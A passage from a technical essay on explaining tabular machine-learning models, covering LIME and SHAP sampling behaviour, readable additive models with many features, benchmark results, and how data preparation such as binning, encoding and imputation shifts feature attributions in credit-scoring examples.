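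*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes the same problem for images. With 20 image patches and a width of 0.25, a copy missing one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about two random copies in 100,000 are missing at most one. The data then have so little influence that LIME's penalty on large coefficients pulls the explanation towards zero. In one example, two runs with 16,384 copies each produced explanations with a Jaccard similarity below 0.4, where 1 means the explanations are the same.

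Tan and colleagues' solution is to build the weights into the sampling, by keeping each patch with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)),

where σ is the width. With enough copies this gives the same explanation as LIME's weights, and it wastes far fewer of them. But someone still has to choose a sensible width. At σ = 1 the formula removes 27% of patches. At 0.25 it removes about one patch in nine million, so nearly every copy is the original image.

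LIME's documentation lists an option for tables that centres the altered inputs on the case. It is off by default, and in the source code it has no effect on numerical features unless the analyst also turns off the bands. In the savings example with 1,000 features, the option greatly improves the two effects, from 0.065 and 0.064 to 0.092 and 0.003. But it also gives the applicant with $4,000 a negative balance in about 31% of the altered inputs. Because the other 999 features change at the same time, her savings effect is an average over people who differ from her in almost every other respect. This doesn't matter if the model adds up separate effects, but it can mislead if the effect of savings depends on her other features.

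### Ten reasons out of five hundred

LIME shows ten features by default, because a list of 500 coefficients would be too long to be useful. According to the documentation, it first fits a formula to all the features, keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value, and then refits it using only those. With 1,000 features and 5,000 altered inputs, the first fit has only five inputs per coefficient, so the choice of features can depend partly on chance. To check this, Visani and colleagues suggest running LIME several times and averaging the share of features that each pair of runs has in common.

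A stable list can still leave out most of the explanation. Suppose a model adds up 500 yes-or-no features, and our applicant has the unfavourable value for every one. Ten of them lower her score by 0.008 each, and the other 490 lower it by 0.0005 each. Her score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.50.

The ten largest features lower the applicant's score by 0.08 in total, while the 490 small ones lower it by 0.245. If she improved everything on LIME's list, she would score 0.48 and the bank would still refuse her.

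The surrogate's R² gives little warning of this. If each answer is unfavourable in half of the altered inputs, a formula with only the ten large features has an R² of 0.84. The small effects mostly cancel out in the altered inputs, which each mix favourable and unfavourable answers, but for this applicant they all shift her score in the same direction. The surrogate predicts a score of 0.52 for her, which would mean approval. LIME's software returns this prediction with the explanation, so an analyst who compares it with her real score of 0.40 will notice the problem.

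A list of SHAP values can end with a line for "all other features", because the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average. A list of contributions from a generalized additive model (GAM) can end the same way. In this example, the applicant would see from that line that most of the reason for her refusal is not on the list, but she wouldn't learn what to do about it.

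### KernelSHAP's growing number of coalitions

Each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Twenty features make 1,048,576 coalitions, so with 100 background records an exact calculation would take about 105 million model runs for one applicant. With 500 features, the number of coalitions has 151 digits.

KernelSHAP's standard software samples 2*d* + 2,048 coalitions by default, or 3,048 for 500 features. Of the possible coalitions of 500 features, 1,000 have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, and these carry only about 15% of the total weight in the regression. Another 249,500 have two present or two absent. The sample contains very few of those and almost none of the mid-sized coalitions.

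How much this matters depends on the model. If the score is a sum of curves, one per feature, the value of every coalition is exactly the background average plus the contributions of its members. A regression on 3,048 coalitions can then recover all 500 contributions without error. KernelSHAP's sampling error comes from interactions between features, so the method is most reliable for additive models, where people can read the contributions directly from the curves without it.

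A simpler way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features in random orders and average the change each one makes. If the change from one feature has a standard deviation of 0.02 across orders, then with 100 random orders the error in its attribution is about 0.02/√100 = 0.002. With 500 features, this takes about 50,000 coalition values, one for each feature in each order. An attribution of −0.03 is then quite reliable. But if the 500 features share a total difference of −0.13 equally, each gets −0.00026, and the error is nearly eight times as large as the attribution. The features with the largest attributions may therefore be ranked correctly even when the order of the rest is mostly noise.

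### Exact values for trees, and estimators that borrow them

Trees allow a shortcut. In a tree of depth six, the path to each leaf tests at most six features, so the calculation for that leaf can ignore the other 494. The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' own Shapley values. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, uses these facts, and its running time grows roughly with

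number of trees × leaves per tree × depth².

The computation has no sampling error and takes about 2.3 million steps for 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, whether the table has 50 columns or 5,000.

TreeSHAP still requires a choice about what it means for a feature to be "absent". One version uses the number of training records that went down each branch, so it needs no background data. Another runs the calculation against background records, which takes longer. The two can give different attributions for the same applicant, though each is exact under its own definition of "absent".

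Some recent estimators use the same shortcut for other models. The analyst samples coalitions, fits boosted trees to their values, and computes the Shapley values of those trees exactly. She then uses random sampling only for the difference between the trees and the real coalition values. The Shapley values of a sum of two functions are the sums of their Shapley values, so adding the two parts estimates the right answer even if the trees fit badly. If the trees fit so well that the standard deviation in the example above falls from 0.02 to 0.002, she needs a hundredth as many random orders for the same accuracy.

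Grouping features also reduces the work. If the analyst sorts 500 features into ten groups, such as income, savings and past payments, and treats each group as one player, there are only 1,024 coalitions and she can evaluate all of them. The result is also short enough to read. But a group's total can hide large effects in opposite directions. If one late payment lowers an applicant's prediction by 0.05 and a long record of other payments raises it by 0.05, "past payments" gets an attribution of about zero.

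### A readable model with 500 curves

Interpretable models also become harder to inspect as the number of features grows. A GAM with 500 features has 500 curves, and any of the 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs of features could have a two-feature term. At ten seconds each, reading the curves would take about 83 minutes, and reading heatmaps of all the pairs would take almost 350 hours.

Searching for useful pairs of features is harder than computing the curves for individual features. Fang and colleagues give a running time for boosted additive models that grows in proportion to the number of features, so 500 curves take about ten times as long as 50. But ten times as many features make about a hundred times as many pairs, which also raises the risk of false discoveries. With 500 features, there are about 125,000 pairs, so if a useless pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking as good as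 a useful one, about 125 useless pairs would pass.

The model remains exact at any size. An applicant can still see the contribution of each of her 500 features, and an engineer can still check any curve. But they can no longer take in the whole model, which was a large part of the argument for using it.

Developers can limit the number of curves during training. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, make sparsity a requirement for a readable pricing model, along with such things as an exact description of each feature's effect. Their model has a small neural network for each feature and each chosen pair. They train models of this kind by minimising the average error plus a weighted sum of penalties. A common penalty for sparsity gives the objective

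½ × (average squared error) + λ × Σ ‖*f*ⱼ‖,

where ‖*f*ⱼ‖ is the typical size of the curve for feature *j*, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose three unrelated features would have curves of size 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 without the penalty. With λ at 0.05, the sizes become 0.25, 0.05 and zero. The third feature is out of the model, but the penalty has also flattened the two curves that remain. The developer can correct this by retraining those two without the penalty.

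Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend component-wise boosting, which builds an additive model in small steps. At each step the algorithm tries every feature and updates only the curve of the feature that reduces the error most. Features that are never chosen stay out of the model. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) normally visits every feature in turn, so it has a curve for each one, however flat. Anyone who wants an EBM with few features has to select them separately.

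### Choosing among features that carry the same information

Large tables often contain many versions of nearly the same fact. A credit file might include counts of late payments over both 12 and 24 months. For most people the two counts give a lender much the same information, so a sparse model will probably keep only one, and which one it keeps can depend on small chance variations in the training data.

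The choice between the 12-month and 24-month counts matters a lot for an applicant whose only late payment was 18 months ago. Her late payment appears only in the 24-month count, so only the version of the model that uses that count penalises her, although the two versions may be equally accurate overall.

If 500 features form 50 groups of ten near-duplicates, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to pick one from each group. Rudin's argument that many good models exist is therefore especially strong for wide tables, but so is the objection that any one of them is arbitrary. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) considers how to choose among additive models of similar accuracy to suit a particular user.

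Liyanage and Thayasivam give a real example, though on a small table. They trained an EBM to predict whether people in American census records earn more than $50,000. Sex was its fourth most important feature, with an average contribution of 0.437. They then tuned the training settings with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex fell to tenth place, with an average contribution of 0.140, and accuracy barely changed. Developers can therefore have a lot of freedom over how heavily a model relies on a feature. But the records contain a relationship feature with the values "husband" and "wife", so a model can rely less on the sex feature without losing the information it carries. A reader who sees only a flatter curve for sex can't tell whether the model treats women differently than before.

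Grouping the two late-payment counts also helps here. A developer can replace them with their average, or keep both curves and report only their sum. The sum is more stable than either curve because retraining tends to shift weight from one to the other, but it is stable mainly for people whose two counts agree. The applicant who paid late 18 months ago has counts that differ, and gets the full penalty, half of it or none, depending on how the model divides the weight between them.

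### Accuracy with a few dozen features

On small tables, readable models are often as accurate as the alternatives, which is why the difficulty of reading 500 curves matters. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce results from the EBM software's documentation for three datasets, none with more than about 30 features. The measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

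| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, ties with the EBM on two datasets. On heart disease it does worse than both the EBM and logistic regression, so more careful tuning might have helped it. Liyanage and Thayasivam's own tuning of the EBM raised its ROC AUC on the census data by less than 0.001, though it cut the training time from 240 seconds to 26. An additive model with 14 curves and a few heatmaps is small enough for a patient person to read.

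Three datasets chosen by a model's developers are weak evidence about tables in general. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training records each. They used these to compare 16 kinds of model, including EBMs, and tried most kinds with one default configuration and 200 random ones. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search for it. Each model's final version could combine several configurations.

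TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win about ten comparisons for every one it loses. With tuning and combining, the top three models on the main leaderboard were TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP, and CatBoost came fourth. TabM and RealMLP are neural networks, while LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted-tree programs like XGBoost.

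The EBM therefore finished behind at least two boosted-tree programs. But Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin, so a model that loses by 0.001 on every dataset gets the same rating as one that loses by 0.1. A bank would want to know the size of the gap on its own data.

Combining configurations also complicates the comparison, because some of the EBM's rating may reflect the performance of a combination that is harder to read than a single EBM. An average of several EBMs that predict a number is still a sum of curves. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, the usual method is to average probabilities, and the result is no longer an exact sum of curves in log-odds.

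### Foundation models have raised the standard

Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate models on such benchmarks. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes a new table's training records as input, along with the records whose outcomes it must predict, and often needs no further training. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one such model, reproduces the TabArena ratings from October 2026, when the benchmark covered 99 methods. A foundation model called Kumo-Tabular led with 1,957 points, compared with 1,410 for a tuned and ensembled LightGBM.

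The 547-point gap means that Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets, so an EBM that matched LightGBM would still be well behind Kumo-Tabular.

TabArena also measures the size of the gap. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula for what the benchmark calls improvability:

(model's error − best model's error) / model's error × 100%.

Improvability averaged 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. If LightGBM's error on a dataset is 0.100, an improvability of 17.1% means that the best model's error is about 0.083. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, which could be worth a lot of money to a lender with thousands of applicants.

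The gain may be smaller for predicting loan default, which is a noisy problem. *TabAbax* warns that its model may do worse on noisy data with a weak signal, because its developers filtered such tasks out of the training data. Rudin's argument for simple models was also mainly about noisy problems.

Foundation models, now the most accurate models on these benchmarks, are also harder to explain. They aren't trees, so TreeSHAP's fast, exact algorithm doesn't apply to them, and an analyst who wants SHAP values has to go back to sampling coalitions of features.

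### Where simpler models fall behind

*TabAbax* also reports results from BeyondArena, a benchmark with 142 datasets and 41 methods. It doesn't include EBMs, but it does include linear models. Their ratings, with tuning and combining for all but Kumo-Tabular, were:

| Model | 98 classification datasets | 44 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,405 | 1,498 |
| LightGBM | 1,143 | 1,170 |
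| Random forest | 962 | 924 |
| Linear | 949 | 793 |

Linear models were about level with random forests on classification, which includes yes-or-no outcomes such as default, but far behind when the outcome was a number. On the classification datasets, their average rank was 29.4, slightly worse than the random forest's 28.9. Their harmonic mean rank, which rewards placing near the top, was better, at 16.6 against 22.0, because they did very well on a few datasets. A low average rating is therefore a poor reason to skip the linear model on a new dataset.

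Additive models fail when the outcome depends on a combination of several features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for their interpretability, and adds that they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. An extreme example is an outcome that is "yes" exactly when an odd number of three yes-or-no features are "yes". If all eight combinations are equally common, no single feature or pair of features helps predict the outcome, so an EBM with two-feature terms can do no better than guessing. Adding three-feature terms would solve this case, but with 500 features there are 20,708,500 possible triples.

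*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) tries a different kind of readable model, which adds up a small number of products of one-feature curves. It compared models it classes as interpretable on 27 regression datasets, counting the lowest error on each dataset as a win. A version of the new model with up to ten products won on nine datasets, a version with at most two products won on four, EBM won on five and LightGBM won on three. The ten-product version took about 100 hours to train in one exceptional case. It is also less clear that people can read the new model, because the effect of one feature in a product depends on all the others. An applicant couldn't check how her savings contributed without the rest of her record.

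The most encouraging result with thousands of features dates from 2015, when Rich Caruana and colleagues trained additive models with two-feature terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data had thousands of features and covered hundreds of thousands of patients, and the researchers reported accuracy comparable to the best black boxes of the time. This is good evidence that a large number of features doesn't by itself make additive models inaccurate, though it predates tabular foundation models. Such a model is still hard to read. A doctor could understand its prediction for one patient by looking at the largest contributions, but nobody could understand the whole model, because that would mean keeping thousands of curves in mind.

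TabArena's overall ratings don't show how well each approach copes with many features, because they combine narrow and wide tables and don't account for how many curves an EBM uses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of 16 interpretable models, describes guidance on their relative performance as still limited.

A bank can fill this gap for its own data. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. With 500 features, the bank could train additive models limited to 10, 20, 40 and 80 curves, and compare them on fresh records with boosted trees and a foundation model. If accuracy stops improving at 20 curves and the black boxes do no better, the bank has little reason to use 500 features. If the 20-curve model is three percentage points less accurate, the bank knows how much accuracy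 it would give up for a model that people can read.

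## How data preparation changes an explanation

A model with only 20 curves can still be hard to understand if nobody outside the bank knows what its 20 columns mean. An attribution is a number for one input column, but people read it as a statement about the applicant's age, savings or housing. An analyst has usually transformed these facts first. Age can enter a model as 32, as a number of standard deviations from the average, or as a 1 in a column labelled "26 to 35", and each version can lead to a different attribution for age.

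Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that analysts make data preparation choices routinely, usually for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and rarely record them with the explanation. In *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark of 101 tabular datasets, the standard preparation fills missing numbers with the median and missing categories with the most common one, and replaces categories with integers. *ScoringBench* warns that such choices can materially affect a model's performance. They can also affect explanations, even when performance hardly changes.

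### One answer in several columns

One-hot encoding turns the applicant's answer about housing into three columns, and exactly one of them is always 1. This means the bank can write the same model in several ways. Suppose half of past applicants own their homes, 40% rent and 10% have another arrangement, and the model scores renters 0.10 lower than everyone else. The formula could subtract 0.10 for "rents". It could instead subtract 0.10 from everybody and add it back for "owns" and for "other". Every real applicant gets the same score from both formulas, but a renter's SHAP values differ:

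| Formula | Rents = 1 | Owns = 0 | Other = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.10 for renting | −0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Adds 0.10 for owning or other | 0 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The first explanation attributes the prediction to her renting, and the second attributes it mostly to her not owning. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a medical model with separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker". An explanation may attribute a patient's low risk of lung cancer to both columns, as if they were separate reasons, or almost entirely to one of them. Hwang and colleagues measure the total effect of such a feature by adding up the attributions of its columns.

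Adding up the housing columns' attributions works for the two housing formulas, but it can fail when the model's columns interact. SHAP and LIME may change each column separately, which creates records of people with two kinds of housing or none. If the three housing columns are drawn independently at the rates above, 52% of the records are impossible in this way.

Suppose a model has one income column and two housing columns, "owns" and "rents". It scores high earners 0.6 and low earners 0.4, whether they own or rent. It returns 0.5 for records with both kinds of housing or neither, but the training data had no such records. If we explain the score of a low earner who rents, using one high earner who owns a home as the background data, SHAP attributes −0.133 to income and −0.033 to each housing column. Housing therefore gets a total of −0.067, although it makes no difference to any real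 applicant's score. If we treat the two housing columns as a single feature when computing SHAP values, housing gets zero and income gets the full −0.20.

The usual alternative to one-hot encoding is to give each category an integer. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) points out that this creates an artificial order. Suppose housing has three equally common categories, and renters score 0.4 while owners and others score 0.5. With codes of 0 for owners, 1 for renters and 2 for others, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so a linear surrogate gives housing a weight of zero. Swapping the codes for owners and renters changes the weight to 0.05 per step.

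One-hot columns can also make the text of an explanation strange. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) turned SHAP values into text for a model that predicts whether customers will leave a phone company. One explanation gave a customer's two-year contract as a reason to expect them to stay, and gave the fact that the same contract was not month-to-month as a reason to expect them to leave.

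### Converting standardised values back

Standardising changes coefficients but not the model's scores. If *z* = (*x* − μ) / *s*, where μ is the column's average and *s* its standard deviation, then

*a* + *cz* = (*a* − *c*μ/*s*) + (*c*/*s*)*x*.

Dividing a standardised coefficient by the feature's standard deviation gives the effect of one original unit. In standardised form, the simple bank's formula is 0.53 + 0.10 × income + 0.08 × balance, so income seems to matter slightly more than savings. Dividing by the standard deviations, 20 for income and 8 for savings (in thousands of dollars), gives the familiar 0.005 and 0.01 per thousand dollars, which make savings seem twice as important. Both comparisons are correct, but the first is per standard deviation and the second is per thousand dollars.

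Exact SHAP values don't have this problem, because they are in units of the score. The applicant gets −0.05 for income and −0.08 for savings whether or not the bank standardises, as long as the formula stays equivalent and the analyst prepares the background data in the same way. But if the bank retrains the model with a method that penalises large coefficients, changing a column's scale can produce a different model.

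Some transformations have no single factor for converting effects back to the original units. If a model adds 0.25 times the natural logarithm of income in thousands of dollars, another $1,000 raises the score by about 0.012 for an applicant who earns $20,000 and by about 0.005 for one who earns $50,000. An explanation in terms of log income has to give the effect at the applicant's own income or show a curve of how the score changes with income.

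Conversion can also go wrong. In the phone company study, which standardised its numerical features, one printed explanation includes a customer's "tenure of 6487.79". The dataset records tenure in months, so this customer would have joined about 540 years ago. A mistake in converting values back may be the cause. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that transforming the model's columns back to a readable form is as essential as preparing the data for the model.

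### Bins and merged categories

Hwang and colleagues illustrate binning with four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 40 and 50. Ann, the 30-year-old, is unusually young in this group. If an analyst sorts the ages into "below 50" and "50 and above", she falls in the same bin as the two 40-year-olds and no longer stands out.

Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the score for each year of age. The average age is 40, so Ann's SHAP value for age is 0.01 × (30 − 40) = −0.10. The analyst then replaces each age with the median of its bin, which is 40 for the three younger applicants and 50 for the oldest. The new average is 42.5, and Ann's SHAP value is 0.01 × (40 − 42.5) = −0.025. The model's formula hasn't changed, but the apparent effect of her age has shrunk by three quarters. Her score has also risen by 0.10, because the model now receives 40 instead of 30.

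Merging categories can remove an effect from an explanation. Suppose homeowners score 0.5, renters 0.4 and people who live with family 0.6, and the last two groups are equally large. If the bank merges those two groups and retrains the model, it will probably give the merged group about 0.5. Housing then gets an attribution near zero, which is accurate for the new model. But this doesn't show that renters and people living with family repay at the same rate, because the merged category no longer distinguishes them.

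### Answers that the applicant never gave

The applicant did not say how long she had been in her job, so the bank filled in the median of 40 months. Suppose the model adds 0.002 to its output for each month in the job, and the average in the prepared data is 55 months. SHAP attributes 0.002 × (40 − 55) = −0.03 to her time in the job. If the bank had filled in the average, the attribution would have been zero.

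*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves this second result for a linear model with one feature. The attribution depends on a value's distance from the average, so a value equal to the average always gets zero. The missing answer could still have mattered. If the applicant had been in her job for 100 months, recording that would have raised her score by 0.09. The zeros also lower the feature's average importance across applicants, so a question that many people skip will look less important than one with the same coefficient that everybody answers.

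Vo and colleagues then removed values at random from real datasets, filled them in by several methods, and trained a linear regression on each result. They compared its predictions with the true outcomes, and its SHAP values with those of a regression trained on the complete data. These are the average squared errors on California house prices with 40% of the values missing:

| How they filled the gaps | Error in predictions | Error in SHAP values |
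|---|---|---|
| Column average | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Random forests (missForest) | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| Estimates from correlated columns (DIMV) | 0.268 | 0.067 |

Of the three imputation methods, the one with the worst predictions had the most accurate SHAP values. A bank that picks an imputation method by test accuracy may therefore pick one that distorts its explanations. With only 20% of values missing, the most important feature overall changed from latitude to the median income of the neighbourhood under every method.

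Vo and colleagues also tested XGBoost, which accepts missing values directly, and its SHAP values were much further from the reference. That comparison is unfair to XGBoost because the reference came from a linear regression, and boosted trees can have different SHAP values from a linear model even when no data are missing.

*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers data pooled from several sites, some of which never collected certain features. Imputing the missing values before computing Shapley values introduced a systematic bias, with squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that avoid imputation. Sampling more coalitions would not remove this bias.

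### Explaining the whole pipeline

Many of these problems go away if the explainer works with the application form instead of the prepared columns. Hwang and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of repeated SHAP runs. They treat the preparation *T* and the trained model *g* as one function of the raw record *x*:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*T*(*x*)).

SHAP alters the raw record, the pipeline prepares the altered record, and the model scores it. To treat housing as "absent", SHAP replaces the whole answer "rents" with another person's. The one-hot step therefore always produces a valid set of columns, and housing gets one attribution instead of three.

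Explaining the prediction in terms of the original form also makes a blank answer easier to interpret. Suppose the model subtracts a further 0.02 when the "was blank" column is 1, which it is for 10% of applicants. In the prepared columns, the applicant gets −0.03 for a job of 40 months and −0.02 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.018 for the blank. The form-level explanation combines these into −0.048 for leaving the question unanswered. She can check that against what she wrote, without wondering where the 40 months came from.

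TreeSHAP's fast calculation works on the columns that the trees use, so explaining a prediction in terms of raw features usually requires a slower method that only queries the pipeline. Hwang and colleagues accepted the longer computing time so that they could compare trees and neural networks in the same way.

Working with raw features doesn't prevent impossible combinations of answers, such as Patel's example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate, or settle which people should serve as background data. If categories have integer codes, summarising the background data with K-means can cause a new problem, because K-means averages the codes. An average of 1.4 doesn't match any occupation, so the one-hot step in Patel's pipeline would have turned it into a row of zeros, which represents a person with no occupation.

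Reporting an explanation in terms of the raw features does not undo binning. If the model uses the band "26 to 35", an explanation can report one number for "age 32", but the applicant's age will not change her score until she turns 36. If the form asks for the same fact twice, the two raw features will still split the credit for it. The American census file that Patel used records education both as a category and as a number, and Patel dropped the number for this reason.

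### How far binning moves the ranking

Hwang and colleagues' 2025 study measured these effects on two sets of census records from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and eight features, and was used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features, and was used to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The researchers used XGBoost and one-hot encoded every category. In their main experiments, they changed how the data represented age or race, trained a new model on the changed data, and computed the model's SHAP values.

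Age was divided into bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of people. On the income data, age became more important on average as the number of bins grew, which makes sense because narrower bins preserve more of the original information. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. When it had been a person's most important feature, it often fell three to five places.

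For race, they started from four categories (White, Black, Asian and other) and merged them in various ways. Every version that separated one group from everyone else reduced the average importance of race on the income data. Separating White people from the rest reduced it only slightly, but far fewer people then had race as their most important feature. Merging White people with Black or Asian people could bring the importance of race close to zero. A company could exploit this by choosing bins or categories that make a protected feature such as age or race look unimportant.

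Patel asked whether LIME is as sensitive to data preparation as SHAP, and whether the resulting changes in explanations are larger than the random variation between runs. The experiment used 120 people from a 1994 census file and a random forest of 200 trees that predicts high income. Patel trained the forest once on exact ages and did not retrain it. For each comparison, Patel grouped ages into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest. With three bins of equal width, every age below 41.3 was replaced with 29.2.

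### Why binning first means explaining someone else

Patel shows with a short derivation that freezing the forest does not isolate the effect of binning on a KernelSHAP explanation. Let *q* be the binning step, which changes only age. Let mix(*x*, *b*, *S*) be the record that KernelSHAP makes by taking the values of the features in the coalition *S* from the case *x* and the remaining values from a background record *b*.

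The age in the mixed record comes entirely from *x* or entirely from *b*. It therefore makes no difference whether we bin the age before or after mixing:

*q*(mix(*x*, *b*, *S*)) = mix(*q*(*x*), *q*(*b*), *S*).

If we put both sides through the forest *f* and average over the background data *B*, we find that every coalition has the same value in two different problems. In one, we explain the binned pipeline *f*(*q*(·)) at *x* with background *B*. In the other, we explain the original forest at *q*(*x*) with background *q*(*B*). KernelSHAP uses nothing but these coalition values, so for the same sample of coalitions

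KernelSHAP(*f* after *q*, *x*, *B*) = KernelSHAP(*f*, *q*(*x*), *q*(*B*)).

Patel checked this on 12 people in two conditions and found a difference of exactly zero. If ages were replaced with the midpoints of three equal-width bins, our 32-year-old applicant would get the explanation that the original forest gives for someone aged 29.2, compared with people whose ages are also midpoints. Likewise, Ann's −0.025 is the correct SHAP value for a 40-year-old in a group aged 40, 40, 40 and 50. The explanation changes at least partly because the model receives a different age.

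The same argument applies to any preparation that handles each raw feature separately, including standardising and one-hot encoding. Explaining the whole pipeline gives the same values as explaining the prepared columns, provided that the columns made from one answer stay together. The argument fails if the bank estimates a missing answer from the applicant's other answers, because mixing two people's records before imputation can produce a different estimate from mixing them afterwards.

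No such identity holds for LIME, which samples exact ages and fits its line to them, while the forest receives binned ages. When Patel compared the two problems, LIME's coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

### Changes larger than the noise

To measure random variation, Patel reran each method on the unchanged data with different random seeds and recorded how much the age attribution moved. Patel also switched off LIME's own bands, which would otherwise have binned age in every condition. The table shows the typical change from binning, divided by the typical change from rerunning:

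| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Binning changed KernelSHAP's age attribution by more than its noise in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. Even where the ratio of change to noise was below 1, any change in LIME's attribution was a real effect of binning, because Patel used the same random draws before and after binning and different draws to measure the noise. Someone comparing two ordinary runs of LIME wouldn't notice an effect that small.

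A change can be large relative to KernelSHAP's noise and still not matter, because that noise was only about 0.0004 on the probability scale. With three equal-width bins, the typical change was 0.0215, or about two percentage points, which could affect how a reader judges the role of age. With ten equal-count bins, it was 0.0009, which is too small to matter.

The forest's predictions hardly changed. At most 5.8% of the 120 people got a different predicted class, and the forest's ROC AUC on all the test records never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. But depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept their predicted class while their SHAP attribution for age changed by more than it had in 95% of the reruns. Checking accuracy after a change in the data is therefore not enough to show that the explanations are unchanged. LIME's typical R² could not be used to detect the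 changes either, because it stayed at about 0.54 in every condition.

LIME may have appeared more robust than SHAP for any of three reasons. SHAP values have to add up to the change in the prediction, while LIME's intercept can absorb some of that change. LIME's line may also average over several bins and so smooth out the steps. Finally, LIME varied more between runs, which can hide a real effect. Patel considers all three reasons consistent with the results and does not choose among them, so the results do not establish that LIME is the more robust method.

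### Twenty places or two

Patel also found that the order of the features barely changed. The typical rank correlation between the original and binned explanations (1 means an identical order) was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the same three features usually ranked highest. These results seem hard to reconcile with shifts of up to 20 places.

The results differ partly because the two studies count differently. The income data in Hwang and colleagues' study has only eight features, so age could move 20 places only if they ranked the one-hot columns separately. Patel ranked 12 whole features, so none could move more than 11 places. Also, 20 places is the largest shift for any person, whereas 0.979 is a median over people.

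A rank correlation also hides the movement of a single feature. For *n* features whose ranks change by *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the formula is

1 − 6 × Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

An applicant who wants to know whether her age was the main reason for a decision would learn little from a rank correlation over the whole list of features, because the correlation can stay high when age changes position. If age falls two places among 12 features and the two it passes each rise one, the squared rank changes sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the correlation is 0.979. If age falls from first to fifth and the four it passes each rise one, the correlation is still 0.930. In Patel's coarsest condition, age moved at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP.

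The designs also differ, because Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each version of the data, so the model's reliance on age could change. When Patel trained a second forest on ages in five bins and explained its predictions for 60 people, SHAP's age attribution moved about twice as far as it had with the frozen forest. But retraining can't be the only reason for large shifts. In an example where Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed, age fell from first to fifth in one person's ranking after they sorted ages into 12 bins.

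Their figure of three to five places comes from people for whom age started in first place, so it could only stay there or fall. They also didn't compare these shifts with the variation from repeating the procedure on unchanged data, and their later study found that repetition alone can change SHAP's leading feature. The two studies used different census files and different kinds of model, which could account for some of the gap. The evidence supports the claim that coarse bins can change the size of an attribution considerably, but it is much less certain how often they change the main reason a person receives. Patel binned only age, and Hwang and colleagues changed only age and race.

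### Exact readings of obscure columns

Readable models avoid SHAP's mixed records and random samples, but they also use prepared columns. Zytek and colleagues say, from their experience building machine-learning applications, that models are only as interpretable as their features, and that even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features are obscure. The simple bank's standardised formula is an exact account of the score, but few applicants could use the statement that their balance of −1.0 contributed −0.08.

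Imputation can undermine a readable model in a less obvious way. Suppose a bank uses a generalized additive model (GAM), and estimates missing job lengths from age with the formula

months = 2 × age − 24.

Our 32-year-old gets 40 months. If she were a year older, she would get 42, and at 0.002 per month this would add 0.004 to her score, on top of the change from the age curve. For everyone who leaves the question blank, age therefore affects the score through both the age curve and the job curve, which can't be seen from the curves themselves. If the bank estimates the missing value from several answers at once, the effect depends on all of them together, and the model is no longer a sum of separate curves, one for each answer the applicant gave.

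McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, solve this by leaving the blanks blank. Their model, M-GAM, calculates

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *m*ⱼ + Σ *a*ⱼₖ(*x*ₖ).

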